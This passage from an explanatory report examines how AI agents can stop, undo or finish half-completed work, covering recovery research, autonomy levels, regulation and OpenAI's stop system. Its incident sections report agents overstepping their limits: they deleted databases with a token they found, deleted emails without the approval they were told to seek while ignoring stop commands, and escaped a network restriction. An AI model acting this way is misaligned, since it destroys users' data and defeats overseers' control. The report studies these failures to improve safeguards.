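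The strict instructions could even cause trouble in the database move. Once the agent has closed the old site to orders, it may be unable to rule out harm from copying the records or switching the address. Quitting would end the task immediately and leave the shop closed. Under the instructions, the agent should not quit if another action is definitely safe, and reopening the old site might qualify. But the agent would have to think of reopening it without prompting, since the instructions cover only the consequences of acting. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that quitting is a coarse mechanism and propose that agents learn to choose between asking a question, requesting permission and ending the task.

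### When refusing to act is unsafe

Many safety filters for AI agents block proposed actions that look dangerous. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues object that this leaves the agent doing nothing, which "is not always a safe choice". Their example is an agent that refuses to steer a car approaching an obstacle at high speed.

They borrow their test of safety from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as aircraft and robots. Let *ℓ* measure how far the world is from a failure, such as a collision or an overdrawn account, with negative values meaning that the failure has happened. The value of a situation *z* is

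*V*(*z*) = max over *π* of [ min over *t* of *ℓ*(*s*ₜ) ],

where *π* is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and *s*ₜ is the state of the world at time *t*. For each policy, the formula finds the closest the world ever comes to failure. It then picks the policy that keeps the greatest distance. If *V* is zero or more, some course of action avoids failure. If it is negative, none does.

Halting, or taking no further action, is one of those policies, and it is safe only if the distance *ℓ* never falls below zero. Even when *V* is positive, doing nothing can still end in failure, and then the agent, or something else, has to act. In the paper's driving simulation, the car moves at a constant 10 m/s and the agent can only steer. With an obstacle 26 m straight ahead, an agent that refuses to answer hits it in 2.6 seconds, while one that steers in time can miss it.

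Pandya and colleagues therefore pair a monitor that predicts whether an action will lead to failure with a recovery policy that substitutes a safer action. They tested this system on simulated driving, on shopping within a budget and on giving advice to a human driver. The system was safer and performed the tasks better than filters that only block actions.

The driving result is partly due to the set-up, in which the car cannot brake and inaction is therefore dangerous. In the shopping test, an agent that buys nothing cannot exceed its budget, so blocking its actions is safe, even if it is useless to the shopper. Most office work is probably closer to shopping than to driving until the agent changes something. After it has closed a website or locked an account, the harm can grow while it does nothing. A recovery policy would help only if its designers had counted a closed website as a failure.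 Training the policy only to protect a budget would not teach it to reopen the site.

### Would an earlier stop have helped?

In three incidents from 2026, the answer depended on when the stop came and whether it worked.

Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, said that in April a coding agent deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single call to its hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked for the deletion. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent was trying to fix something unrelated and found an access token on the user's computer that gave it rights over the whole account.

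Only a stop before that call would have prevented the damage, because the deletion took effect at once and the call offered no way to undo it. A person watching the screen could hardly have understood the command in nine seconds, let alone intervened. Railway later recovered the data and now delays such deletions by 48 hours, which leaves time for a stop order to take effect.

In February, an AI agent destroyed the website of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform. The engineer Alexey Grigorev described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*. He had asked the agent to set up a new site using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud servers and keeps a file recording which ones exist. That file was on an old laptop, and without it Terraform treated the existing servers as missing and began to create everything again.

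Grigorev noticed the long list of new servers and cancelled the run, which left some duplicates behind. The agent started to remove them one by one. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied over the old file, and the agent replaced the current one with it. The agent then said it would use Terraform's "destroy" command because that would be cleaner, and Grigorev let it go ahead. The old file listed the real platform, so the command deleted the platform, along with two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff restored the data about 24 hours later.

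Cancelling the first run was sensible, since letting it continue would have made more duplicates, but it left the job half finished, and cleaning up caused the disaster. Stopping the agent before the "destroy" command would have saved the data and left only a few extra servers, which cost a little money but do not endanger anyone's records. Grigorev accepts the blame for trusting the agent with commands like "destroy", and Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop.

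In February, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, reported that an OpenClaw agent connected to her inbox tried to delete her emails without the approval she had told it to seek. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent did not stop despite repeated commands, and Yue had to end the program on the computer running it. She said the agent had lost her instruction when its software condensed a long history to make room for new text.

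An immediate stop was right here. Each email is deleted separately, so stopping after any deletion spares the rest and leaves nothing half done. However, Yue's first attempts to stop the agent were only further messages to it. A similar weakness appeared in July 2025, when an agent from the software company Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes to live systems. The freeze evidently did not block the agent's access to those systems. Fortune (2025) reported that the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

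These cases probably make stopping look better than it is. An agent that wipes a database gets into the news, but when one halts and leaves a shop closed overnight, it looks like an ordinary outage, and the owner may never report it as an AI incident. For now, the argument that halting does harm is based more on how such tasks work than on recorded accidents.

### When stopping is the right response

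Stopping does little harm as long as nothing has taken effect. An agent that has only read files, drafted a reply or worked on a private copy of some code can halt at any point, and its user loses only some time. Many tasks begin with a long period of such work, which is also when an agent is likely to discover that a request is ambiguous. The quitting experiment supports stopping at this stage, even allowing for its generous scoring.

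Stopping midway can also be right, because continuing means trusting an agent that may be the source of the problem. Abdelwahab observes that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse. The events at DataTalks.Club fit that description.

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that leaving the shop closed until morning costs £2,000, and that letting the agent finish the move has a probability *p* of destroying records worth £500,000. Finishing then costs *p* × £500,000 on average, so stopping is cheaper whenever *p* is above 0.4%. If the agent has worked normally and reached a time limit, *p* may be 0.1%, which makes the average cost of finishing £500, less than the cost of stopping. If, at the same step, it has just confused the old server with the new one, *p* may be 5%, which raises the average cost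 of finishing to £25,000 and makes stopping the better choice.

An agent that has only looked something up in another company's system may still have changed that system, and this is not always obvious from the tool's name alone. For example, opening a single-use link uses it up, and requesting a price may reserve the goods for an hour.

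## How can an agent's half-completed work be undone, finished or held?

Database engineers dealt with half-completed work long before AI agents existed, usually by using transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect wholly or not at all. When a bank's database moves £100 between two accounts, it debits one and credits the other. If the computer crashes between the two steps, the database finds the unfinished transfer in its log when it restarts and cancels the debit.

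Engineers call this all-or-nothing property atomicity. Databases usually combine it with three other properties, and the four together go by the acronym ACID. Consistency means the data still obey the database's rules after a transaction, isolation means simultaneous transactions do not disturb one another, and durability means a finished transaction survives a crash.

An agent can seldom put a whole job into one transaction. Databases commonly lock records during a transaction, so a job that takes an hour could keep anyone else who needs those records waiting for an hour. The job may also involve several organisations. An airline, a hotel and an email server share no database that could cancel all their changes together.

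### Sagas and the point of no return

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed a way round the waiting. They split a long transaction into a series of short ones, each of which takes effect by itself and then lets other work proceed. Each step has a compensating action, a new action that offsets its effect. If the fourth of five steps fails, the system runs

*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *C*₃, *C*₂, *C*₁,

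where *T* is a step and *C* its compensating action. The fourth step needs no compensation because it is a small transaction itself and leaves nothing behind when it fails.

A saga gives weaker guarantees than a transaction. Either every step completes or compensating actions amend the work done so far, but other people can see and use the result of the first step while the fourth is still running.

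When later steps depend on earlier ones, an agent has to undo the later steps first. For example, an agent that opened a customer account and then placed an order on it has to cancel the order before closing the account. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* allows the system to undo independent steps in another order or at the same time. Under this pattern, the system records how to undo each step as it works. An agent should keep that record outside the language model's working text, since Summer Yue's agent lost an instruction when its software condensed a long history.

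Some steps have no compensating action, so designers of sagas identify a pivot, the step after which the system can only go forward. The system can undo everything until the pivot, and must then be able to repeat each remaining step until it succeeds. According to arc42's *saga pattern*, an irreversible action such as a payout or an email should be the pivot or one of the repeatable steps after it, because the system cannot retract it if a later step fails.

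In the database move, cancelling the old host is the pivot. After that, people can no longer reverse the move and can only finish it.

### Why retries need idempotent actions

Finishing a job often means retrying a step, which is dangerous if the first attempt worked and only the reply was lost. An idempotent action is safe to retry because it has the same effect whether it is done once or several times. An agent can repeat "set the delivery date to Friday" without changing the result, but repeating "pay £1,200" would send the money twice.

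An agent can make a payment idempotent by attaching a key, a label unique to that payment. The bank records each key and does not pay twice for the same one.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents cope when an outside system makes a change but its confirmation never arrives. Each trial ran twice, once normally and once with this fault. The main study included 2,880 such pairs across 12 workflows, including payments, customer records and cloud servers.

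The agents completed 84% of the workflows when no reply was lost. When a reply was lost in one of the workflows they had completed, they recovered correctly only 47% of the time. Agents that just tried again duplicated an effect in 53% of trials.

Attaching keys to every call that changed something reduced duplicates only to 45%, because the receiving systems recognised keys in just three of the 12 workflows. Those three produced no duplicates, although simple retries had duplicated the payment in one of them, a wire transfer, in 35% of trials. In the five workflows with no protection, every retry trial produced a duplicate. An agent's developer therefore cannot make retries safe without support from the bank or hotel that receives them.

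The main study used two small Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Sah and colleagues found the same gap between ordinary competence and recovery in two larger commercial models. A better model could check with the bank whether the payment went through before trying again.

If the software computes the key from the contents of the call, as it did in these tests, an agent that rewords the payment reference on its second attempt creates a new key and could still pay twice. A key based on the invoice number would be safer. Neither retries nor keys worked well when a fault occurred partway through a change with several parts.

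### Reversible, compensable and irreversible effects

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) uses a holiday booking to show why one recovery method cannot suit every action. An agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then sends a confirmation email. If the flight booking fails, the other steps cannot all be handled the same way.

| Effect | Class | How to respond if the trip falls through | What remains |
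|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable hold on a flight | Reversible | Release the hold | Little more than a record at the airline |
| Hotel with a cancellation fee | Compensable | Cancel and pay the fee | The cost of the fee |
| Confirmation email | Irreversible | Send a correction | A message that somebody may have acted on |

An action's class can change with time. Cancelling a hotel booking may be free until 6 pm and cost the full price afterwards. A system's owner can also change the class, as Railway did when it began to delay database deletions by 48 hours.

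Whether an agent can delay an action matters as much as whether it can undo it. An email cannot be unsent, but the agent can easily hold it for a minute before sending it. A hotel room may go to somebody else in that minute, so it is better to book it and cancel later if necessary. If the agent can neither delay nor undo an action, such as buying shares at a price that is about to change, it can only choose whether to act at all.

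### Holding effects until a check passes

Atomix is a layer of software between an agent and its tools that applies this reasoning to each tool call. The holiday booking would go through it as follows:

1. The reservations take effect immediately and return real confirmations.
2. Atomix holds the email and tells the agent that it is in a queue.
3. Once every outstanding call has finished, Atomix closes the list of effects, so that nothing can join it late.
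4. It checks that no earlier work on the same bookings is still running and that the information the agent relied on has not changed.
5. If the check passes, Atomix sends the email and treats the reservations as final. If the flight has failed, it discards the email and cancels the other reservations.

Mohammadi and colleagues compared this with other methods in two experiments. In the first, GPT-4.1 handled 30 simulated customer-service tasks for an online shop, and each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. A task counted as a success only if the agent left no duplicates or other residue. In the second, a workflow failed in one of five ways after the agent had asked to send an email that should no longer go out. They tried each method 500 times.

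| Method | Clean successes with faults | Emails wrongly sent |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 0 of 500 |
| Restore a saved state and replay | 53% | 200 of 500 |
| Compensate after the event, as in a saga | 7% | 400 of 500 |
| Book tentatively, then confirm or cancel | 3% | 0 of 500 |
| No protection | 0% | 500 of 500 |

Only Atomix did well in both experiments. Replaying from a saved state completed about as many tasks, and a difference of one success in 30 tasks is too small to matter. But replaying restores the agent's records, not the recipient's inbox, and some replays sent the email again. Compensation failed in the email test for the reason the table of effects suggests.

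The fault test is harsher than ordinary work. When the researchers lowered the fault rate to about 12% and made the faults arrive in bursts, Atomix succeeded in 67% of tasks and an agent with no protection succeeded in 60%. The researchers wrote the competing methods themselves, inside one test program, so the figures do not measure any commercial product's performance.

Atomix depends on somebody labelling each tool correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately mislabelled the email tool, 300 of the 500 unwanted messages went out. The prototype runs as a single program on one computer, and they have not tested it across several machines.

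#### Checking the whole job

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses harm that is not visible in any single step. In its example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret access key, summarises the log and drafts a message to colleagues. Reading logs and messaging colleagues are both routine, but together they could reveal the key.

Cordon, a system described in a paper of the same name, makes an agent's file changes in a private copy and holds its outgoing messages in an outbox. It records which results came from which earlier ones, so it can detect, for example, that a summary derives from a log containing a secret. Before anything takes effect, Cordon checks the combined result against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the system's policy. If the check fails, it discards the copy and the messages.

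An unprotected agent broke the policy in all 45 risky workflows. Stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14 of these violations and detected another five too late to stop them. Cordon stopped all 45. However, Chen and colleagues built the workflows around five kinds of risk that become clear only from several steps together, which Cordon is designed to detect. The result shows that Cordon works on its intended problem, but not how often such problems arise or whether an attacker could get round Cordon.

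A separate test of Cordon's undo used 15 trials with scripted mistakes and no language model. Cordon reversed each mistake in about four thousandths of a second, and the task could resume every time. A common alternative, restoring files with the version-control program Git, left a median of 73 differences and never allowed the task to resume. Git with an extra clean-up step allowed it to resume in 12 of the 15 trials. These trials covered only files, which are much easier to restore than a booking or a payment.

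On two standard sets of harmless tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it. The protection covers only actions that pass through Cordon in a form it can interpret, so a plug-in that contacts an outside service directly can bypass Cordon.

#### Discarding failed attempts

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) adapts all four ACID properties to agents. In each cycle, the paper's data-analysis agent explores the data, runs code and checks the result. Only results that pass enter the agent's workspace and memory. The system discards a failed attempt and tries again, up to a limit.

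The check combines error messages, a second review by a language model and a measure of confidence based on the probabilities the model gave to its own words. If the evidence does not raise the model's confidence in its code, the code is probably not based on that evidence, and the agent tries again.

Sun and colleagues report a 10.6% improvement in analysis quality over leading agents, including Claude Code, on data-analysis benchmarks. Few of those tasks would harm anyone if the agent stopped halfway, because a failed attempt mostly leaves unwanted files in a private workspace. The result is therefore evidence for keeping unfinished work private, but it provides little evidence about how to recover from a payment already sent.

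### Planning the way back

Effects that cannot be delayed need a compensating action instead. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the 1987 idea to groups of agents working on a shared plan. The system pairs each step with a compensating action and records what that action needs to work. For example, if the flight booking fails, the system cancels the hotel and train bookings without waiting for a person.

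SagaLLM also keeps a graph of which steps depend on which others, and under what conditions. After a failure, it follows the graph to find the affected steps, so it does not have to undo everything. In one scenario from the paper, a traffic alert disrupts a wedding guest's journey, and the graph shows which parts of the journey and which later errands need a new plan. Because language models are poor at finding their own mistakes, a separate agent checks critical steps using a short, focused set of information.

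Chang and Geng report that this kept plans more consistent than language models alone did. Their scenarios are planning problems in which a cancelled train is only an entry in a plan, whereas a real train company could refuse the refund.

STRATUS, a system for agents that repair cloud services, bases its compensating actions on what the agents have done. According to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the agents work in short transactions, and a dedicated undo agent keeps a stack of their actions. The newest action comes off the stack first, so the undo agent works in reverse order. At the end of each transaction, STRATUS uses a single severity score to check whether the repair has made the problem worse. If it has, the undo agent reverses the repair.

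Suppose a service has a severity score of 10, and restarting two of its servers raises the score to 14. The undo agent would return the servers to their earlier condition before the repair agents try something else. But this doesn't protect against harm that the score doesn't measure. For example, a repair that stopped the errors by turning customers away might look like an improvement.

*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, compares the STRATUS rule to a rollback mechanism and lists it among recommended practices. It adds that the evidence for those practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments, so it is unclear how well they would work on a live service.

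### Looking for an undo before the act

The system that Kang and colleagues built, POLAR, looks for the way back before the agent acts and blocks the action if it cannot find one. A person first writes down, for each tool, whether another tool can reverse it. POLAR then searches backwards from the proposed actions for a sequence that would undo them, and scores each step of that sequence:

| What the written rules say | Score |
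|---|---|
| Another action reverses it exactly | *w* |
| It can be reversed while some condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another action compensates for it at a cost | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| It uses something up or affects the outside world irreversibly | 0 |

Here *w* is the rule-writer's confidence, from just above 0 to 1. The sequence gets the score of its worst step, and POLAR blocks any sequence that scores below 0.80.

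Take an example with full confidence and made-up losses. A refundable flight scores 1 and a hotel booking with a loss of 0.1 scores 0.9. Together they score 0.9, so POLAR lets them go ahead. If the hotel's loss were 0.25, the combined score would be 0.75 and POLAR would block them both. Adding an irreversible email would bring the score to 0.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with 150 attempted runs for each combination of model and setting. The average task score, which runs from 0 to 1, improved in eight of the 18 combinations. The weaker models gained most, and the airline was the only setting in which most models improved. Qwen3-8B's airline score rose from 0.35 to 0.46. The strongest model, Qwen3.5-27B, did worse in all three settings, and its shop score fell from 0.38 to 0.17.

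A plausible reason is that customers often want the irreversible action, so a rule that blocks cancellations does not help a capable agent that is correctly cancelling an order. The same experiment tested a simplified version of SagaLLM's approach, which improved the average in seven of the 18 combinations, also mainly with the airline.

Task scores do not measure prevented harm. An agent might lose points because POLAR blocked a correct refund, or because it blocked a disastrous one and the customer's request stayed open. POLAR can ask the user to confirm instead of refusing, which would probably suit capable agents better. Kang and colleagues did not compare the scores for that option. Finding an undo sequence does not prove that it would work, because POLAR relies on the written rules and does not simulate the action first.

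### Where recovery breaks down

Compensating for an action can leave some of its effects in place. If an agent charges a customer £1,200 and refunds it the next day, the customer may have missed a rent payment in between. If it books a hotel's last room and later cancels, a traveller who found the hotel full may already have gone elsewhere. *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, a survey of the theory, notes that true reversal is often impossible once a system has acted on the real world.

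The undo can also fail. Third Bit's *The Saga Pattern* therefore requires every compensating action to be idempotent and safe to retry. If undoing a job takes five steps and each works 98% of the time, all five work only about 90% of the time. With three attempts per step, the figure rises above 99.99%, but only if the failures are independent. If the hotel's booking system is down, three quick attempts will probably all fail.

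When retries run out, arc42 has the system alert a human operator, so somebody must be available to respond. arc42 also warns that a slow payment can go through after its refund, so the customer loses the money even though every step reported success. There has been little research on this stage. Sah and colleagues list five kinds of fault, including a fault during compensation, but their experiments cover only three of the other four.

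Even systems that hold effects back can leave a job half done if it has several irreversible effects. Once the check has passed, Atomix sends the effects one after another. If the first email goes out and the second keeps failing, Atomix stops and records what went out and what did not. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, no layer between the agent and its tools can prevent such partial failures, because the outside services would have to agree to act together.

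#### Agents working side by side

Two agents that share data can spoil each other's work even if neither makes a mistake. Suppose one agent is cancelling an order while another is changing its delivery address. Both see that the order is active and plan accordingly, and the shop ends up with a cancelled order and instructions to deliver it.

Mohammadi and colleagues reproduced this with four simulated agents. When the agents locked the order only during each call, each run had about five conflicts, because another agent could change the order while the first was still planning. Locking the order for the whole job prevented every conflict but made agents wait. Atomix also prevented every conflict, by making an agent start again if its information was out of date.

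Undoing work is also harder when one agent's work depends on another's. If one agent books a hotel and a second arranges a taxi to it, cancelling the hotel leaves a taxi going to the wrong place. SagaLLM's graph would catch this if both agents recorded their steps in it, but agents from different companies are unlikely to share a graph.

#### The cost of waiting

Holding effects back slows the work, mainly when people have to approve them. In Cordon's tests, the average risky task took 25.6 seconds without protection and 31.4 seconds, or 23% more, when a person approved every flagged action. Excluding the wait for approval, the protected tasks were about a quarter faster than the unprotected ones because the agent called the language model less often. The approvals therefore added roughly 12 seconds per task, though they could add an hour if the approver were away.

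A held effect can also become out of date. While a purchase waits for approval, the price may rise or the goods may sell out. The agent cannot get an answer to an email that is still in the outbox, so a job that depends on the answer has to stop or be split into two transactions. If it is split, the first part has to take effect before the second has succeeded.

### The agent's memory needs undoing too

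Cancelling a booking does not remove it from the agent's records. If an agent has noted that its user will be in Lisbon on Tuesday, it may keep declining meetings for that day after cancelling the trip. Deleting the note may not help if the agent has copied the trip into a summary of the week.

Ding and colleagues therefore define recovery strictly, asking whether a system can also roll back the information derived from a faulty record and the decisions that record affected.

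The survey's finding that rollback is the rarest capability applies to published research on persistent memory and doesn't measure how many commercial agents can undo their actions. It is based on works from four research databases, covering 2023 to 2026 and some earlier foundational papers, coded by what each reported testing. The collection was limited in scope and not meant to be complete. It excluded applications that merely use an off-the-shelf memory, and may only partly cover systems such as Cordon that mainly control external effects.

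Rollback can create a new weakness, and Ding and colleagues list rollback as a possible target for attackers. For example, an attacker who triggers a return to last week's records might restore a permission that the user withdrew yesterday.

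## Who should hold the fallback duty for an AI agent?

Software can undo, finish or hold back much of an AI agent's work, but somebody has to make sure recovery starts and deal with whatever it leaves unresolved. Published autonomy levels and official guidance for agents mostly cover who approves an action and who supervises the agent, with much less detail on who must act when the agent fails.

### Six candidates

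Whoever performs the fallback must be able to notice the failure and have the power to act in time, and few candidates can reliably do both.

| Candidate | Ability to notice the failure | Power to act in time |
|---|---|---|
| The user who gave the task | Good while watching, poor otherwise | Can often stop the agent, but may have no access to the systems it changed |
| The organisation that deploys the agent | Good if it monitors the agent and has somebody on duty | Usually has the accounts and contracts needed for repairs |
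| The model's developer | Limited to what passes through its own servers | Can cut off the model, but seldom repair anything |
| The software that runs the agent | Good for errors and missed deadlines, poor for valid commands that nobody wanted | Almost instant, if it has the right permissions |
| The agent itself | Has the plan and the history, but may be the source of the fault | Fast, as long as it still works |
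| The owner of the outside system | Limited to the calls that reach that system | Can refuse, delay or sometimes reverse them |

A user who is watching the agent work on their own systems can hold the duty. At DataTalks.Club, Alexey Grigorev noticed the unexpected servers and cancelled the run. But a traveller who asks an airline's AI agent for a refund cannot see or correct the airline's records. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines the user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. If one agent passes a job to another, a rule that gives the duty to "the user" could therefore leave no human holding it.

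The organisation that deploys an AI agent is usually the best-placed human candidate for the fallback duty, but it can respond at 2 am only if the alarm reaches someone who is awake and allowed to act. At Lewisham, the incident controller had the duty to decide but did not hear about the stranded train for 38 minutes.

A model's developer can stop an agent whose model runs on the developer's servers, but it rarely has the customer's bank login or database password. If the deployer runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer can't even stop the agent.

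The software that runs the agent passes the model's tool calls to outside systems, so it can block a call, or start a compensating action if the agent stops responding. However, the call that deleted PocketOS's database was valid because the agent's access token allowed it, so a check for errors would not have stopped it.

The agent has the most information about its own half-finished work, but a crashed agent can't repair anything and a confused one may do more damage. Osogami (2025) also warns in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* that advanced agents could disable kill switches to preserve themselves. An agent in sole charge of its own fallback could keep running without disabling anything.

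The owner of an outside system can protect it from every agent at once, as Railway did by delaying deletions. But each owner sees only part of an agent's task. For example, a hosting company can delay a cancellation without knowing that the customer's shop is still closed.

### Autonomy levels for agents

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. They treat the level as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. Their descriptions also cover what happens when the agent gets stuck.

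| Level | User's role | When the agent cannot continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user is already directing the work and carries on |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent reports the problem, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent asks for help; the user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take control |
| 4 | Approver | The user resolves the problem, such as a failure that blocks the work |
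| 5 | Observer | The agent keeps trying or changes its approach; the user can only shut it off |

The Level 4 user, who acts as an approver, is much like the fallback-ready user of a Level 3 car, but a car under UN Regulation 157 stops itself if its user does not respond. Feng and colleagues set no time limit for the approver's reply and give no general rule for what the agent should do if none comes. In their example, an agent that needs an access key works around the problem if the user cannot supply one. That is acceptable when the agent is writing a research report, but not when it has half completed a payment.

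Level 4 also depends on the agent recognising that it needs help. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may struggle to tell which actions are consequential, and that a disengaged user may approve them without thinking.

Nobody has to bring a Level 5 agent's work to an end state. The user has an emergency switch that ends all the agent's activity, but Feng and colleagues leave the switch's design open. A Level 5 car, by contrast, must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

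The proposed test has a similar gap. Testers first run the agent without help, and it counts as Level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it doesn't, they give it more help in each round until it does. If the chosen rate is 95%, an agent that completes 96 of 100 tasks by itself gets Level 5, whether it abandons the other four harmlessly or deletes a database in each. J3016 separates Level 3 from Level 4 by who has to deal with cases like those four.

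Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate when the agent's tools or surroundings changed. Such a certificate could easily also name who must act if the agent fails.

Newer schemes do not close the gap:

- *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels, points to J3016 as a scale that can anchor regulation, and calls for stricter governance at higher levels. But it describes the Level 4 user as someone who gives a green light in specified risk scenarios, and leaves out the duty to deal with failures.
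- *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines levels AL0 to AL4 by how people and AI divide authority. The fallback does need authority, but a programmer with authority to reverse a faulty release may be asleep when it goes wrong.
- *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, sets the user roles beside a scale that describes the AI as a consultant or collaborator. These labels describe how the two share the work, which does not settle who cleans up after it.

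Osogami would instead regulate how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. In the simplest version, if experience shows that sequences of up to *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk, the agent may take *T*. This limits how long an agent can run unsupervised but doesn't control the state in which it pauses. In the database move described earlier, a limit of one step would pause the agent with the shop closed. Osogami is mainly concerned with catastrophes caused by thousands or millions of actions, and a closed shop is minor by comparison. For everyday work, the limit would need to take into account safe stopping points as well as the number of actions.

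### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring an end state. It places duties on the provider, which puts an AI system on the market, and on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. A company that builds an agent on somebody else's model is normally the provider of that agent, so the model's developer does not necessarily have these duties.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text from July 2026, requires the provider of a high-risk system to enable human overseers to intervene in it and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

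An off switch alone may not meet this requirement. A button that stopped the agent partway through the database move, with the shop still closed, would halt it, but arguably not in a safe state. But Article 14 doesn't define a safe state or set a time limit, and it requires providers to give overseers these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

The provider must make it possible to stop the system, but the deployer decides who can do so. Article 26 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also suspend use of the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring someone to act on a failure, but suspending an agent does not finish or undo its work.

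Article 15 requires providers to make high-risk systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may do this through redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans", but the article does not require such plans or specify what state they should lead to.

None of these requirements applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the requirements were due to start, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The Act's bans on certain practices already apply, but they do not cover half-completed tasks.

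Even then, many agents will fall outside the rules. The stand-alone high-risk category covers uses such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. It would cover an agent that rejects job applicants, but probably not one that moves a shop's database.

### Singapore's guidance

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from its media and technology regulator, IMDA, also covers ordinary business agents. Version 1.5 came out in May. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

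IMDA asks organisations to define who is responsible for what, internally and with their suppliers. It recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and accepts that people cannot continuously oversee every agent at scale. Its levels of human involvement draw on work by Feng and colleagues, and one level requires a person's approval at "critical steps or failures". An organisation that followed this guidance would have to decide for itself who holds the fallback duty, and could reasonably choose different people for different tasks.

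Dayos, one company in the framework, similarly scored each type of request to its internal IT agent by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Example | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets and access requests | The agent, once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 30% | Repairs to links between systems | The agent diagnoses the problem, and an engineer approves the repair |
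| 10% | Security changes and releases to live systems | People only |

Dayos makes the fallback easier by keeping the agent away from actions whose damage would be hardest to repair. But its rules mainly set in advance who may act. If the agent gives the wrong person access to a folder, staff can withdraw the access after the next audit, but the person will still know what they read. So even when an action is reversible, somebody needs to notice the mistake quickly.

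### Why a 35-second stop is not an end state

Developers have started to publish how quickly they can stop a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes this system, which tracks and stops the work of models across the company's research computers. Other AI models monitor the research models' reasoning and actions. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署"Control Room"控制系统* (2026) explains that these monitors can raise an alert or pause a job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room, and the servers refuse the job's next request for model output. This can take up to 35 seconds because the system that authorises requests stores permissions temporarily. OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate.

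If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the servers also refuse all requests from the jobs it covers until it is working again, much as a train's brakes stop the train if they fail.

This stops the model from producing more text but doesn't deal with the effects of text already produced. If an agent has started a script that deletes 10,000 files, the script can finish without any more output from the model. An agent that makes two tool calls a second could also make 70 more calls before the stop takes effect. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds.

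Stopping a research job may be nearly enough. OpenAI runs its training without internet access, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), so a halted job should leave little behind outside the company. Control Room does not cover OpenAI's public services, which have their own shutdown procedures. If a stop failed in the same way there, it could leave thousands of customers' agents halfway through their work at once.

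The 35 seconds also begin only when a person decides to intervene or a monitoring system triggers an intervention. On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and although people could have stopped the run by hand, nobody did for another two and a half hours.

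OpenAI already had a rule closer to a human fallback duty. Under its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, teams should pause a flagged activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This gives the duty to identifiable people, sets a deadline and makes stopping the default if they are unsure. If the rule covered the September run, the team missed the deadline by about two hours.

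### The case for the running software

Only software can respond quickly enough to many failures. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a layer outside the model that checks an agent's work at seven points, from forming a plan to recording the result. The layer can pause the work, ask a person, reduce the agent's permissions, or change, delay or roll back an action. In tests of the core program, each decision took less than ten microseconds.

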